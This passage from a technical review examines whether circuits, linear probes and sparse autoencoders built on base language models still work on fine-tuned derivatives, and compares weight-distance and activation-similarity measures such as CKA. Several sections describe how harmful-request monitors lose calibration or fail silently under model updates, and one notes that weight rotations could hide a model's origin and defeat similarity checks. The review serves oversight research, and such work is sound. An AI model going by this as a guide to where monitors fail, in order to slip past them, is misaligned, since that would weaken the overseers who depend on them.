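In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) applied this test to a circuit of 72 heads in Llama-7B that tracks which object is in which of seven boxes described in a prompt. They ran the same heads, unchanged, in three derivatives. Faithfulness was 0.97 in a chat model and 0.89 and 0.88 in two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, while random sets of 72 heads had almost no accuracy.

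The arithmetic models were also better at the task, answering 82% of questions correctly compared with 66% for the base model. The old circuit alone reached 72% to 73% in them. The team searched for the arithmetic models' own circuits and found 175 heads, including roughly all of the old ones. The original finding was still correct but incomplete, since more than half of the heads were new. Prakash and colleagues report that Jain and colleagues (2024), who studied fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks in small artificial models, also found that fine-tuning rarely altered existing capabilities.

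Later studies compare the connections between heads as well as the heads themselves, and find that the connections change more. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) found that fine-tuning added and deleted connections mainly in the middle layers and left the early layers almost untouched. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have learned, for example by stating that Lionel Messi plays basketball. In three model families, the base models went along with a one-sentence falsehood 65–87% of the time, and instruction tuning reduced this to 22–37%. Yet on average the base and instruction-tuned models shared between seven and nine of their ten most important heads.

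The team measured overlap as the number of shared connections divided by the number of all connections on either list. The overlap fell as the team compared more connections, from 0.67 in every family for the top ten to between 0.35 and 0.47 for the top thousand. The team had fixed its main comparison at the top 50, where the overlap was 0.39 to 0.61. It expects tools built on the base models to transfer directly because it considers the circuit preserved, but it did not test any.

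Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) tested transfer in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, and their results show why overlap is not enough. They studied anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls a model's estimate towards it. They ran each model on a prompt without the number, keeping the values on the circuit's connections and replacing all others with those from the prompt that contained the number. Faithfulness here is the share of the number's effect on the model's preference for the correct answer that the circuit alone can undo.

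With circuits made of the top 5% of connections, base and instruction-tuned models shared 64% to 66% of them. For high numbers, a circuit from one version often worked well in the other. For low numbers, it sometimes failed:

- In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.17, compared with 0.41 for the model's own.
- In the Qwen2.5-7B base model, the instruction-tuned model's circuit had a faithfulness of 0.29, compared with 0.92 for the model's own.

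The Qwen result is the clearer failure, because even the Llama model's own circuit performed poorly at this size, but the Qwen result concerns transfer in the reverse direction. A more informative comparison in the same study is within a single model, where the circuits for low and high numbers worked almost interchangeably. They shared 66% to 71% of their connections, only slightly more than the circuits of base and instruction-tuned models did. Circuits with nearly equal overlap therefore transferred very differently, probably because a few connections matter far more than the rest.

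Overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) compared the 200 most important neurons for three tasks in two small models and their instruction-tuned versions. Only 8% to 29% of these neurons were the same in both versions, although both sets were concentrated in the same layers. Figures this low are hard to interpret without knowing how much repeating the search on the same model with different prompts would change the list. Still, a claim that a circuit survived means little unless it specifies whether the circuit consists of layers, heads, connections or neurons.

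### Probes on real successor models

Probes have a more immediate practical use than circuits, since a company may want to keep using a monitor when it replaces one model with the next. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two derivatives of each: the developer's instruction-tuned version and DeepSeek's version fine-tuned on reasoning generated by R1.

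The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. To make the task difficult, the training prompts included harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" On unseen prompts of the same kind, the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models. Moving them to the derivatives changed the score by between −0.011 and +0.027. On a second set of prompts from other sources, the change was between −0.015 and +0.053.

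The probes still worked well even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Geometry explains part of this. If each kind of prompt forms a cloud that is equally wide in every direction, rotating the direction by an angle $\theta$ leaves a probe with $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the two clouds. At 30° that is 87%, which would lower a ROC-AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. On the models fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that this formula predicts. Some of the rotation was presumably in directions that the probes do not use.

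The size of the rotation did not predict the change in ROC-AUC. But no probe lost much, so the study can't show whether a larger rotation would predict a serious failure. The wording of the prompts, which stays the same when the model changes, also helped the probes. A classifier given only the text scored 0.73 on the first set. A probe for something the text does not reveal, such as whether the model is being deceptive, might transfer less well.

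ROC-AUC also depends only on how the scores are ranked, whereas a working monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds a set threshold. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmful-sounding but harmless requests on the base models, and 38% to 68% on the R1-trained derivatives. The probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but their scores had shifted, so a company that kept the old threshold would have had many more false alarms.

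Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, found that probes trained on base models transferred to the instruction-tuned versions for some properties but not others.

### A collapse under simulated drift

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a model's activations, then tested it on slightly altered activations. Its ROC-AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with more than 80% confidence. Someone monitoring only the classifier's confidence could have missed the failure.

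This collapse occurred under simulated model updates, not real ones. The team simulated updates by adding random noise to the activations, pushing them all in one fixed direction, or rotating them at random. They warn in the appendix that real updates may behave differently.

The changes also appear to have been much larger than the paper states. It describes noise of size 0.02 as a drift of about 1°, but its formula adds noise of that size to each of the 896 numbers in an activation of length 1. The combined noise then has a length of about $0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.6$, which turns the activation by about 31°.

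That is similar to the rotations in Tsatsos's study, where the probes kept working, although he measured the angle between two averages and not between single activations. The contrast probably arises because random noise pushes each text in a different direction, while training tends to move similar texts in similar ways. The collapse that the paper also reports for the fixed direction is harder to explain, because pushing all activations the same way should raise or lower all scores by nearly the same amount and leave their ranking, and so the ROC-AUC, almost unchanged.

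Sahoo and colleagues also report that toxic and harmless comments were harder to separate in an instruction-tuned model than in a base model. But the two models had 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, so instruction tuning may not be the cause. The study does establish that a classifier can fail completely while its confidence stays high. Sahoo and colleagues advise testing classifiers on fresh labelled examples after every update, which is sound even if real updates are usually gentler than those in the study.

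### Why one distance cannot fit every finding

Any one measure of distance, whether based on weights, activations or outputs, gives a single value for how far the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B is from its base model. Du and colleagues found that the truthfulness direction transferred to the tuned model almost perfectly, while the refusal direction had 3% to 8% of the effect it should have had. With any cut-off on that distance, researchers would therefore either trust a refusal direction that no longer works or re-examine a truthfulness probe that still does.

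Measuring the distance separately for each finding, for example as the angle between the two models' versions of a direction, would avoid this problem. But it requires finding the direction again in the derivative, and by then one could simply test the original direction there. A general distance could still be useful for derivatives that have hardly changed. Tsatsos left out models trained only by RL because their activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, which made them too similar to test whether a probe still works after a model changes. Most findings probably carry over at that distance. The difficulty is with derivatives that have changed enough for some findings to fail.

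## Measuring how far the weights have moved

Relative weight change takes the least work of the four candidate distances because it needs only the two models' files. It doesn't require running the models or choosing a text to run them on, a choice that heavily affected the results of the SAE tests.

### Calculating the relative weight change

The calculation should begin with a check that the derivative really comes from the supposed base model. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checked this by calculating the cosine similarity between the two models' weights. The similarity was at least 0.99 for seven instruction-tuned models and their bases, but 0.00 between an SFT version of the small open model OLMo 2 1B and the main published version of its base model. The real parent was a different version of the base model, which the developers had published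 only on a separate branch of the repository.

The next step is to subtract each of the base model's weight matrices from the matching one in the derivative, which gives the update $\Delta W$. The update's Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \Delta W_{ij}^2}$$

Dividing by the norm of the base model's matrix gives the relative weight change, which *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) uses to study models for Earth observation:

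$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{\text{base}} \rVert_F}$$

Two unrelated matrices with equal norms have a relative weight change of about 141%. A value that high can mean that the chosen base model is wrong, but some genuine derivatives reach it too, so the cosine similarity check is still needed.

A single figure for the whole model can hide a large change in one place. Qwen3-8B has 252 matrices in its attention and feed-forward blocks. If they all had the same norm and a developer changed one by 10%, the combined figure for all 252 would be $10\% / \sqrt{252} \approx 0.6\%$. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each layer and component. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) found that fine-tuning a physics model that predicts orbits had changed its early layers by less than 2% and its deep layers by more than 10%.

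*Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a multilingual decision model moved its weights by 6.34, or 0.4% of the released weights' norm of 1,427.2. Fine-tuning left 81% of the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into their initial codes) unchanged, probably because most of the vocabulary never appeared in the training data. Only 6% to 7% of the weights stayed the same in the three layers listed, and 2% in the output head, which produces the model's final scores. Two further fine-tunes were 6.6 to 6.7 from the first and from each other, slightly more than the 6.34 between the first and the released weights.

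### What the spectral norm and the rank add

The Frobenius norm measures the total size of an update but not how that size is distributed. To see the distribution, one can break the update into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part maps input along one direction $v_i$ to output along one direction $u_i$, scaled by a singular value $\sigma_i$. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The *spectral norm* is the largest singular value, which equals the length of the longest output the update can produce from an input of length 1. The *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values.

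A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix whose entries are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about $0.02 \times 4{,}096 \approx 82$. An input of length 1 normally gives an output of length $0.02 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 1.28$. Adding a rank-one update with a norm of 0.8 is a relative weight change of 1%. For an input of length 1 along $v_1$, the update contributes an output of length 0.8, which is 63% of the layer's normal output. The table compares this update with a random one of the same Frobenius norm.

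| | Rank-one update | Random update |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Relative weight change | 1% | 1% |
| Rank | 1 | 4,096 |
| Spectral norm | 0.8 | 0.025 |
| Effect on a random input, relative to normal output | about 1% | about 1% |
| Largest possible effect, relative to normal output | 63% | 2% |

A random input is very unlikely to line up with a particular direction among 4,096. But training builds each update largely out of the inputs it processes, so text that resembles the training data is likely to line up with the update's strongest directions. A derivative can therefore behave like the base model on most text but quite differently on the kind of text its developer trained it on.

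The exact rank is of little use for full fine-tuning, because nearly all such updates have full rank. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and found that 97% of the update's singular values were at least 1% of the largest. The figure for a random matrix of the same shape was 99.6%, so by this count the update looks almost like noise.

The *stable rank* is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, so a few strong directions make it small. As a share of the maximum possible rank, it was 0.097 for the update and 0.436 for the random matrix. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared Frobenius norm in the update, compared with 0.6% in the random matrix. The update had a few strong directions and many weak ones, so a count of directions mostly reflects the weak ones. For the same reason, the finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that RL updates have nearly full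 rank does not mean that RL spreads its changes evenly across directions.

### A large distance with no change in function

A derivative can also be far from its base by weight and compute exactly the same thing. Many language models use gated feed-forward blocks, which have three weight matrices:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $g$ is a fixed function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Doubling every weight in $W_{\text{up}}$ and halving every weight in $W_{\text{down}}$ leaves the output $y$ the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. Yet the relative weight change is 100% for $W_{\text{up}}$ and 50% for $W_{\text{down}}$. If the three matrices have equal norms, it is 65% for the whole block.

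An SAE or probe on the residual stream would work as well as before, because the activations there have not changed. One fitted to the activations just before $W_{\text{down}}$ would receive values twice as large as those in its training data.

Ordinary fine-tuning would not be expected to produce such a pattern, but a person can create one deliberately. Zhu and colleagues rotated some attention matrices and reordered attention heads in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing its function, then trained it with RL. In the altered layers, the weights that changed overlapped with those changed in an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. Someone could use such rotations to hide a model's origin, and they would also defeat the cosine similarity check.

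### Typical values for public derivatives

Altaf measured thirteen public pairs of models. The table shows the results for ten of them, averaged over the attention and feed-forward matrices. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The three OLMo rows are successive stages, each measured from the stage before.

| Derivative | Relative weight change | Weights exactly unchanged | Stable rank (random update) |
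|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B Instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 0.051 (0.432) |
| SmolLM2-1.7B Instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.075 (0.336) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B Instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 0.280 (0.434) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.082 (0.373) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 12.7% | 1.5% | 0.124 (0.342) |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.080 (0.336) |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.012 (0.336) |
| OLMo 2 1B, RL | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.013 (0.336) |
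| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% | 0.191 (0.432) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% | 0.200 (0.432) |

Most instruction-tuned models have moved by 6% to 13% of the size of the original weights, but two from the same family can differ sixfold. Qwen trained its specialised code and mathematics models on far more data, and these have moved by about 100%. Their cosine similarity with the base model was only 0.20 to 0.60.

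Weight changes of the same relative size can improve a model or ruin it. Altaf added random updates to the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, matching the size of the real post-training update in each matrix. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 6%. The real update produced the instruction-tuned model, which scored 64.5% with its own prompt format.

It is easy to estimate how far quantisation moves the weights. Suppose a 4-bit format stores the weights from the worked example in groups of 128, with 15 evenly spaced values per group. The largest weight in a group is typically about 0.056, so the spacing is $0.056 / 7 = 0.008$. Rounding to the nearest value then gives a typical error of $0.008 / \sqrt{12} \approx 0.0023$, or about 12% of the typical weight. With 8 bits and 255 values, the same calculation gives about 0.6%. By this measure, a 4-bit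 copy of a model is as far from the original as most instruction-tuned models are from their bases, even though rounding involves no training.

For a given set of storable values, rounding each weight to the nearest one minimises the weight distance but not the change in the layer's output. Some quantisation methods therefore round certain weights to a value other than the nearest, so a better quantised model can have a larger weight distance than a worse one.

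### The pattern that reinforcement learning leaves

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, confirmed that rounding hides many of the small weight changes that RL makes. When they repeated the training with 32-bit weights instead of bfloat16, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse. The share of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of distance.

Rounding also affects the measured rank of an update. In the RL stage of OLMo 2, only 3% of the update's singular values exceeded the largest that Altaf's simulated rounding errors produced. Much of the measured rank may therefore be due to rounding error. Comparisons of models that differ this little should use the original 32-bit weights, if the developer has published them.

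Rounding only partly explains where the changes appear. Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights for any two runs overlapped by 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. They also found that RL barely changed the singular values of the weight matrices and barely rotated the matrices' strongest directions, while SFT changed both much more.

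Studies disagree about which layers RL changes. Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly all layers and matrices, except the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that most changes from both RL and SFT were in the middle layers, and that SFT also changed the output head substantially. The two studies used different models, so layer-by-layer results for one RL derivative may not hold for another.

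The strongest direction of an RL update seems to matter far more than the rest. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that it determines the gains in reasoning. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) reports that a model given only this direction reasons about as well as the fully trained one. However, the test first scales the direction up until its Frobenius norm equals that of the whole update, which would multiply it by five if it held 4% of the squared norm. The result shows that one direction can be enough when scaled up, but not that the others have no effect at their normal strength.

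### New directions from low-rank adapters

Because a low-rank adapter has so few directions to use, its update can have a large spectral norm for its size. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for the consequences in the fine-tuned matrices. They compared each matrix's ten strongest singular directions after training with all its singular directions before training. They called a direction an *intruder dimension* if it had low cosine similarity with every original direction.

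Models fine-tuned with LoRA had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none. To test whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting, the team scaled them down after training. In LLaMA2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics with a rank-256 adapter, reducing the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. Still, the LoRA models generally forgot less than the fully fine-tuned ones, so the number of intruder dimensions cannot be used to compare forgetting across fine-tuning methods.

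The number of intruder dimensions is also an incomplete measure for a single adapter. *VeFA* (2025) found intruder dimensions in LoRA models for several language tasks, but in some layers a moderate number of them carried much of the update, while in others a large number carried little of it.

*The Intruder Threshold* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses the base model's singular values to calculate how strong an update to each matrix must be before an intruder dimension appears. An update in a new direction becomes one of the matrix's strongest directions only above this threshold, and is otherwise hard to distinguish from the existing directions. For the random matrix in the worked example, the threshold is 1.28. The rank-one update of 0.8 would therefore not count as an intruder dimension, even though it can add 63% to the layer's output. Finding such an update requires examining the difference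 between the base and new matrices, not just the new matrix.

The predicted thresholds were within a factor of two of the measured ones for 82% of the matrices. They also explain why full fine-tuning creates almost no intruder dimensions. It spreads its update over hundreds of directions, and even the strongest was 100 to 200 times too weak to reach the threshold. The same LoRA recipe with rank 256 put intruder dimensions in 91% of the matrices of Mistral-7B and in none of those of OLMo-2-7B.

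Xie and Alanwar then tested whether the location of a change matters when its size stays the same. They applied the Mistral adapter only to matrices above their thresholds or only to those below, with the same total Frobenius norm in both cases. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they changed the matrices above the thresholds, and to 39 when they changed those below. Mistral is an extreme case, since the corresponding difference on Qwen and Llama models was only about 1.5-fold.

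Adapters often have a small total norm as well. *NormTune* (2026) found that rank-256 adapter methods changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, especially in the early layers. But a small adapter can cause a broad change in behaviour. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a single rank-one adapter on harmful advice in one field can make a model misbehave in unrelated ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust this effect is, reuses the set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. Its adapter multiplies the product $BA$ by a scaling factor of 256, so the number of weights in an adapter is also a poor measure of the size of its update.

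### Whether a weight distance predicts damage

Altaf's experiments with DPO show how little one can tell about what a model has learned from the size and shape of its update. Altaf trained one model on 10,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%. Yet both updates had a Frobenius norm of 1.37, and their stable ranks were 0.053 and 0.055.

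Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether weight change predicts forgetting. They trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it in many ways to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The spectral norm of the update explained 58% of the variation in forgetting and the sum of the absolute weight changes explained 34%, compared with 96% for KL divergence. Some models changed a lot without forgetting, and others forgot a lot after a small change. The network was tiny, and forgetting is not the same as an SAE or probe failing to transfer, but the results give no reason to expect weight distance to predict failed transfer any better.

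A very large relative weight change is still a useful warning. The researchers who found that an SAE failed on Gemma v1 2B attributed the failure to an unusually large change in the weights, and a model whose weights have moved by 90% or more has little in common with its base in weight space. Such a derivative should be tested before anyone applies the base model's tools to it, even though a harmless rescaling could produce the same number. A derivative with a small weight change should be tested too. The rank-one update in the worked example would change the weights by 1%, less than any of the instruction-tuned models in Altaf's table.

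## Measuring how similar the activations are

Unlike a weight distance, a comparison of the two models' activations can show which inputs a change affects, although the result depends on the text used. SAEs and probes also read activations, so an activation distance is more relevant to people who reuse these tools.

### Cosine similarity between matching tokens

The simplest procedure runs both models on the same text and compares the two activations of each token at the same layer. For a base-model activation $h$ and the derivative's activation $h'$, the cosine similarity is

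$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert h' \rVert}$$

and the usual summary is the average over tokens.

The comparison only makes sense if each position in the list of numbers plays the same role in both models. Models trained from different random weights don't have this correspondence. A derivative normally keeps its base model's coordinates because its training starts from weights that already use those coordinates to read from and write to the residual stream.

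Activations can differ considerably even when their cosine similarity is near 1. If two activations have the same length, the difference between them has a length of $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ relative to either one. A cosine similarity of 0.9998 therefore means a difference of 2%, but 0.96 means 28%, and 0.79 means 65%. Tsatsos measured values from 0.79 to 0.96 for the derivatives fine-tuned on R1's reasoning, and the base models' probes still worked on them. In these derivatives, the direction for harmful requests had rotated about as much as the 38 control directions he computed from labels unrelated to safety. The fine-tuning had apparently changed the activations in general, rather than the direction for harmfulness in particular.

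Activations at one layer often share a large component across tokens, which inflates their cosine similarity. Suppose this component makes up 90% of the squared length and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. A cosine similarity of 0.96 then means that the remaining parts, which distinguish one token from another, have a similarity of only $(0.96 - 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6$. Subtracting the base model's average activation from both models' activations before comparing them removes this effect.

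### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a way to compare networks whose coordinates don't match. It compares how each network arranges a set of inputs:

1. Run both models on the same $n$ inputs and record one activation per input. Stack the base model's activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the derivative's as the rows of $Y$.
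2. Subtract the average from each column, which centres the activations on zero.
3. For each model, take the dot product of every pair of activations. This gives an $n$ by $n$ table of how similar the model's activations are for any two inputs.
4. Treat the two tables as long lists of numbers and calculate their cosine similarity.

The version with plain dot products is linear CKA, and the steps reduce to one formula:

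$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

Kornblith and colleagues tested linear CKA on ten image classifiers that had the same design but were trained from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another, which should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the best method that wasn't a form of CKA. On transformers, the type of network behind most language models, all the methods passed the test.

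CKA ignores some changes that matter to anyone reusing a tool:

| Change to all of the derivative's activations | Cosine similarity | Linear CKA | Effect on the base model's probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding the same vector | falls | stays at 1 | all scores shift equally |
| Rotating them the same way | falls | stays at 1 | the probe can fail completely |
| Doubling their length | stays at 1 | stays at 1 | scores spread out around a different centre |

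A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe or SAE will work without refitting. Cosine similarity is the better first measure for a derivative because it depends on the coordinates, as probes and SAEs do. If cosine similarity is low but CKA is high, a shared shift or rotation may explain most of the change, and correcting for it once could repair many tools. If both are low, the model has probably rearranged its activations more thoroughly.

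### Choosing the text, the layers and the tokens

As in the SAE tests, both models need the same text in the same format. Tsatsos gave all the models raw text, without the chat template that marks the user's turn. The text should also include the kind the developer trained the derivative on, since a narrow change may hardly show on other text.

As with weights, results for each layer are more informative than one average. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared base models with their SFT versions for Mistral-7B and for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the 32-billion-parameter model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to roughly 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average activations was below 1 in most layers but exceeded 12 at the end. Fine-tuning would therefore change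 an SAE's inputs much less at a middle layer than at the last one.

Researchers also differ in which tokens they compare. Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations over each text before calculating CKA, Tsatsos averaged them over the last eight tokens of each prompt, and *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) used only the last input token. Averaging over a whole text can hide a change that affects only a few tokens. For a latent or probe that works on single tokens, researchers need to compare activations token by token.

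The very large activations that caused problems in the SAE tests can also dominate CKA. Suppose 10,000 ordinary tokens have activations of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, while the first tokens of 100 texts all have the same activation of length 100. If a derivative kept the first-token activations and replaced the other 10,000 with unrelated ones, CKA would still exceed 0.999. As with the SAE tests, evaluators should report results both with and without the very large activations.

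### The bias of small samples

With too few inputs, CKA is high even for unrelated models. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 columns with other random matrices that had up to 250,000 columns. The more columns they added, the higher CKA rose, although the matrices had nothing in common. An approximation they cite gives the size of the effect. For two unrelated models whose activations spread evenly over $p$ directions, it reduces to

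$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p + n + 1}$$

With 4,096 directions, the score is 0.80 for 1,000 inputs and falls to 0.04 for 100,000. Real activations usually concentrate on fewer directions, which makes the bias smaller.

The bias comes from the diagonals of the two tables, which hold each input's similarity to itself. These entries are positive in both tables, which makes the tables look alike. A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the centring to match. It ranges from −1 to 1, and in Murphy and colleagues' experiments it stayed near 0 for random matrices. According to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the bias also affects methods that use CKA to identify which model another was made from, and debiasing largely removes it. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, 2025) corrects both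 for this bias and for recording only some of the coordinates, but anyone with a model's weights can record them all.

Comparisons between related models also require the correction, because the bias pulls moderate scores towards 1. With 1,000 inputs and activations spread evenly over 1,000 directions, a true CKA of 0.5 comes out as about 0.75. Zhao and colleagues used the standard formula with samples of 1,000 texts, so their scores may be somewhat too high.

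Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) propose a check that works for any similarity measure in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They shuffle one model's inputs so that its rows of activations no longer match the other model's, recalculate the score many times, and count only the part of the original score that exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) ran a shuffled check with 25,000 inputs and got debiased CKA scores of at most 0.00054. Gröger and colleagues also warn against comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the best match, since the highest of many scores is high partly by chance. This is rarely necessary with a derivative, because each layer has an obvious counterpart in the foundation model.

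### Large changes that CKA barely registers

Even with unlimited inputs, CKA can miss the loss of a whole feature. Suppose that each model's activations contain two independent features. The first has a variance of 100 and is identical in both models. The second has a variance of 1 and is unrelated between the models, as if fine-tuning had deleted the old feature and put a new one in its place. Then

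$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100^2 + 0^2}{\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 1^2}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}001} \approx 0.9999$$

Half the features have changed completely, and a probe for the second one would perform at chance. CKA falls by only 0.0001 because it weights each feature by the square of its variance. Cosine similarity falls further, but still averages about 0.99 on a token where the first feature has its typical size of 10.

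Kornblith and colleagues intended directions with high variance to count for more, because networks trained from different starting points tend to agree on them. This weighting is useful for finding matching layers, but a feature that matters for safety may have low variance and so count for little.

The example is realistic for some language models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, where individual activation values reach about 8,000, one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. In others, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of directions to account for the same share. A CKA of 0.99 is therefore stronger evidence of similarity for Llama than for Qwen. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted weak directions from the activations of real networks and found that CKA hardly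 changed, even when the deletion made probes significantly less accurate.

CKA also responds weakly to any small change. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares models by their attention patterns, proves that if the two tables differ by a relative amount $\varepsilon$, CKA falls by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. For Llama-2-7B and a merged derivative, the tables differed by 5.6%, yet CKA was 0.9992. Scores for derivatives therefore cluster just below 1, and rounding to two decimals erases most of the differences between them.

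One partial remedy is to reduce the weight of the strongest coordinates. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five with the highest variance before calculating CKA. In the two-feature example, removing the stronger feature would lower CKA to 0, and dividing each feature by its standard deviation would lower it to 0.5. Reducing the weight of the strongest coordinates works less well in a real model, because features are spread over many coordinates.

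### Low CKA without a loss of function

CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving part of a set of activations far enough in one direction usually makes CKA very low. They demonstrated this with an image classifier's last-hidden-layer activations for 10,000 images, moving those of one class away from the rest without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA dropped to almost 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activations of just one image could also lower CKA drastically, but only over a much larger distance.

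They then trained the network to produce CKA scores of their choosing. They made a map of the scores between all pairs of layers look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, while accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, compared with 85.9% originally. Similarly, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) trained language models with an added objective that rewarded low CKA, which lowered the score without changing the models' predictions.

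Davari and colleagues do not reject CKA, and they note that some of these changes may be uncommon in practice. They advise particular caution when the training procedure is unknown, as it is for many downloaded models. Noise is a more ordinary cause of low scores. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise unrelated to the task can lower CKA between otherwise identical networks.

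Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, including *orthogonal Procrustes*, which finds the rotation that best lines up the two sets of activations and measures the remaining difference. In the two-feature example, a version scaled from 0 to 1 gives 100/101, or 0.99, so the lost feature has about 100 times the effect it has on CKA. The 2023 survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes a study in which Procrustes generally followed changes in behaviour better than CKA, and a comparison in which no measure was consistently best.

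Another measure counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in both models. With thousands of inputs in the two-feature example, close neighbours have to match on both features, so replacing the second feature changes most of the neighbours. Gröger and colleagues show that for unrelated models with $n$ inputs and $k$ neighbours per input, the expected fraction of shared neighbours is $k/(n-1)$, however wide the models are. They used the measure on separately trained models, and it would need testing on derivatives.

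*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and favours model stitching. This method feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connection, and measures how well the combined network performs. Stitching tests whether the second network can use the first's activations, but it takes more work than CKA and does not test a particular probe or latent.

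### Similar activations with different latents

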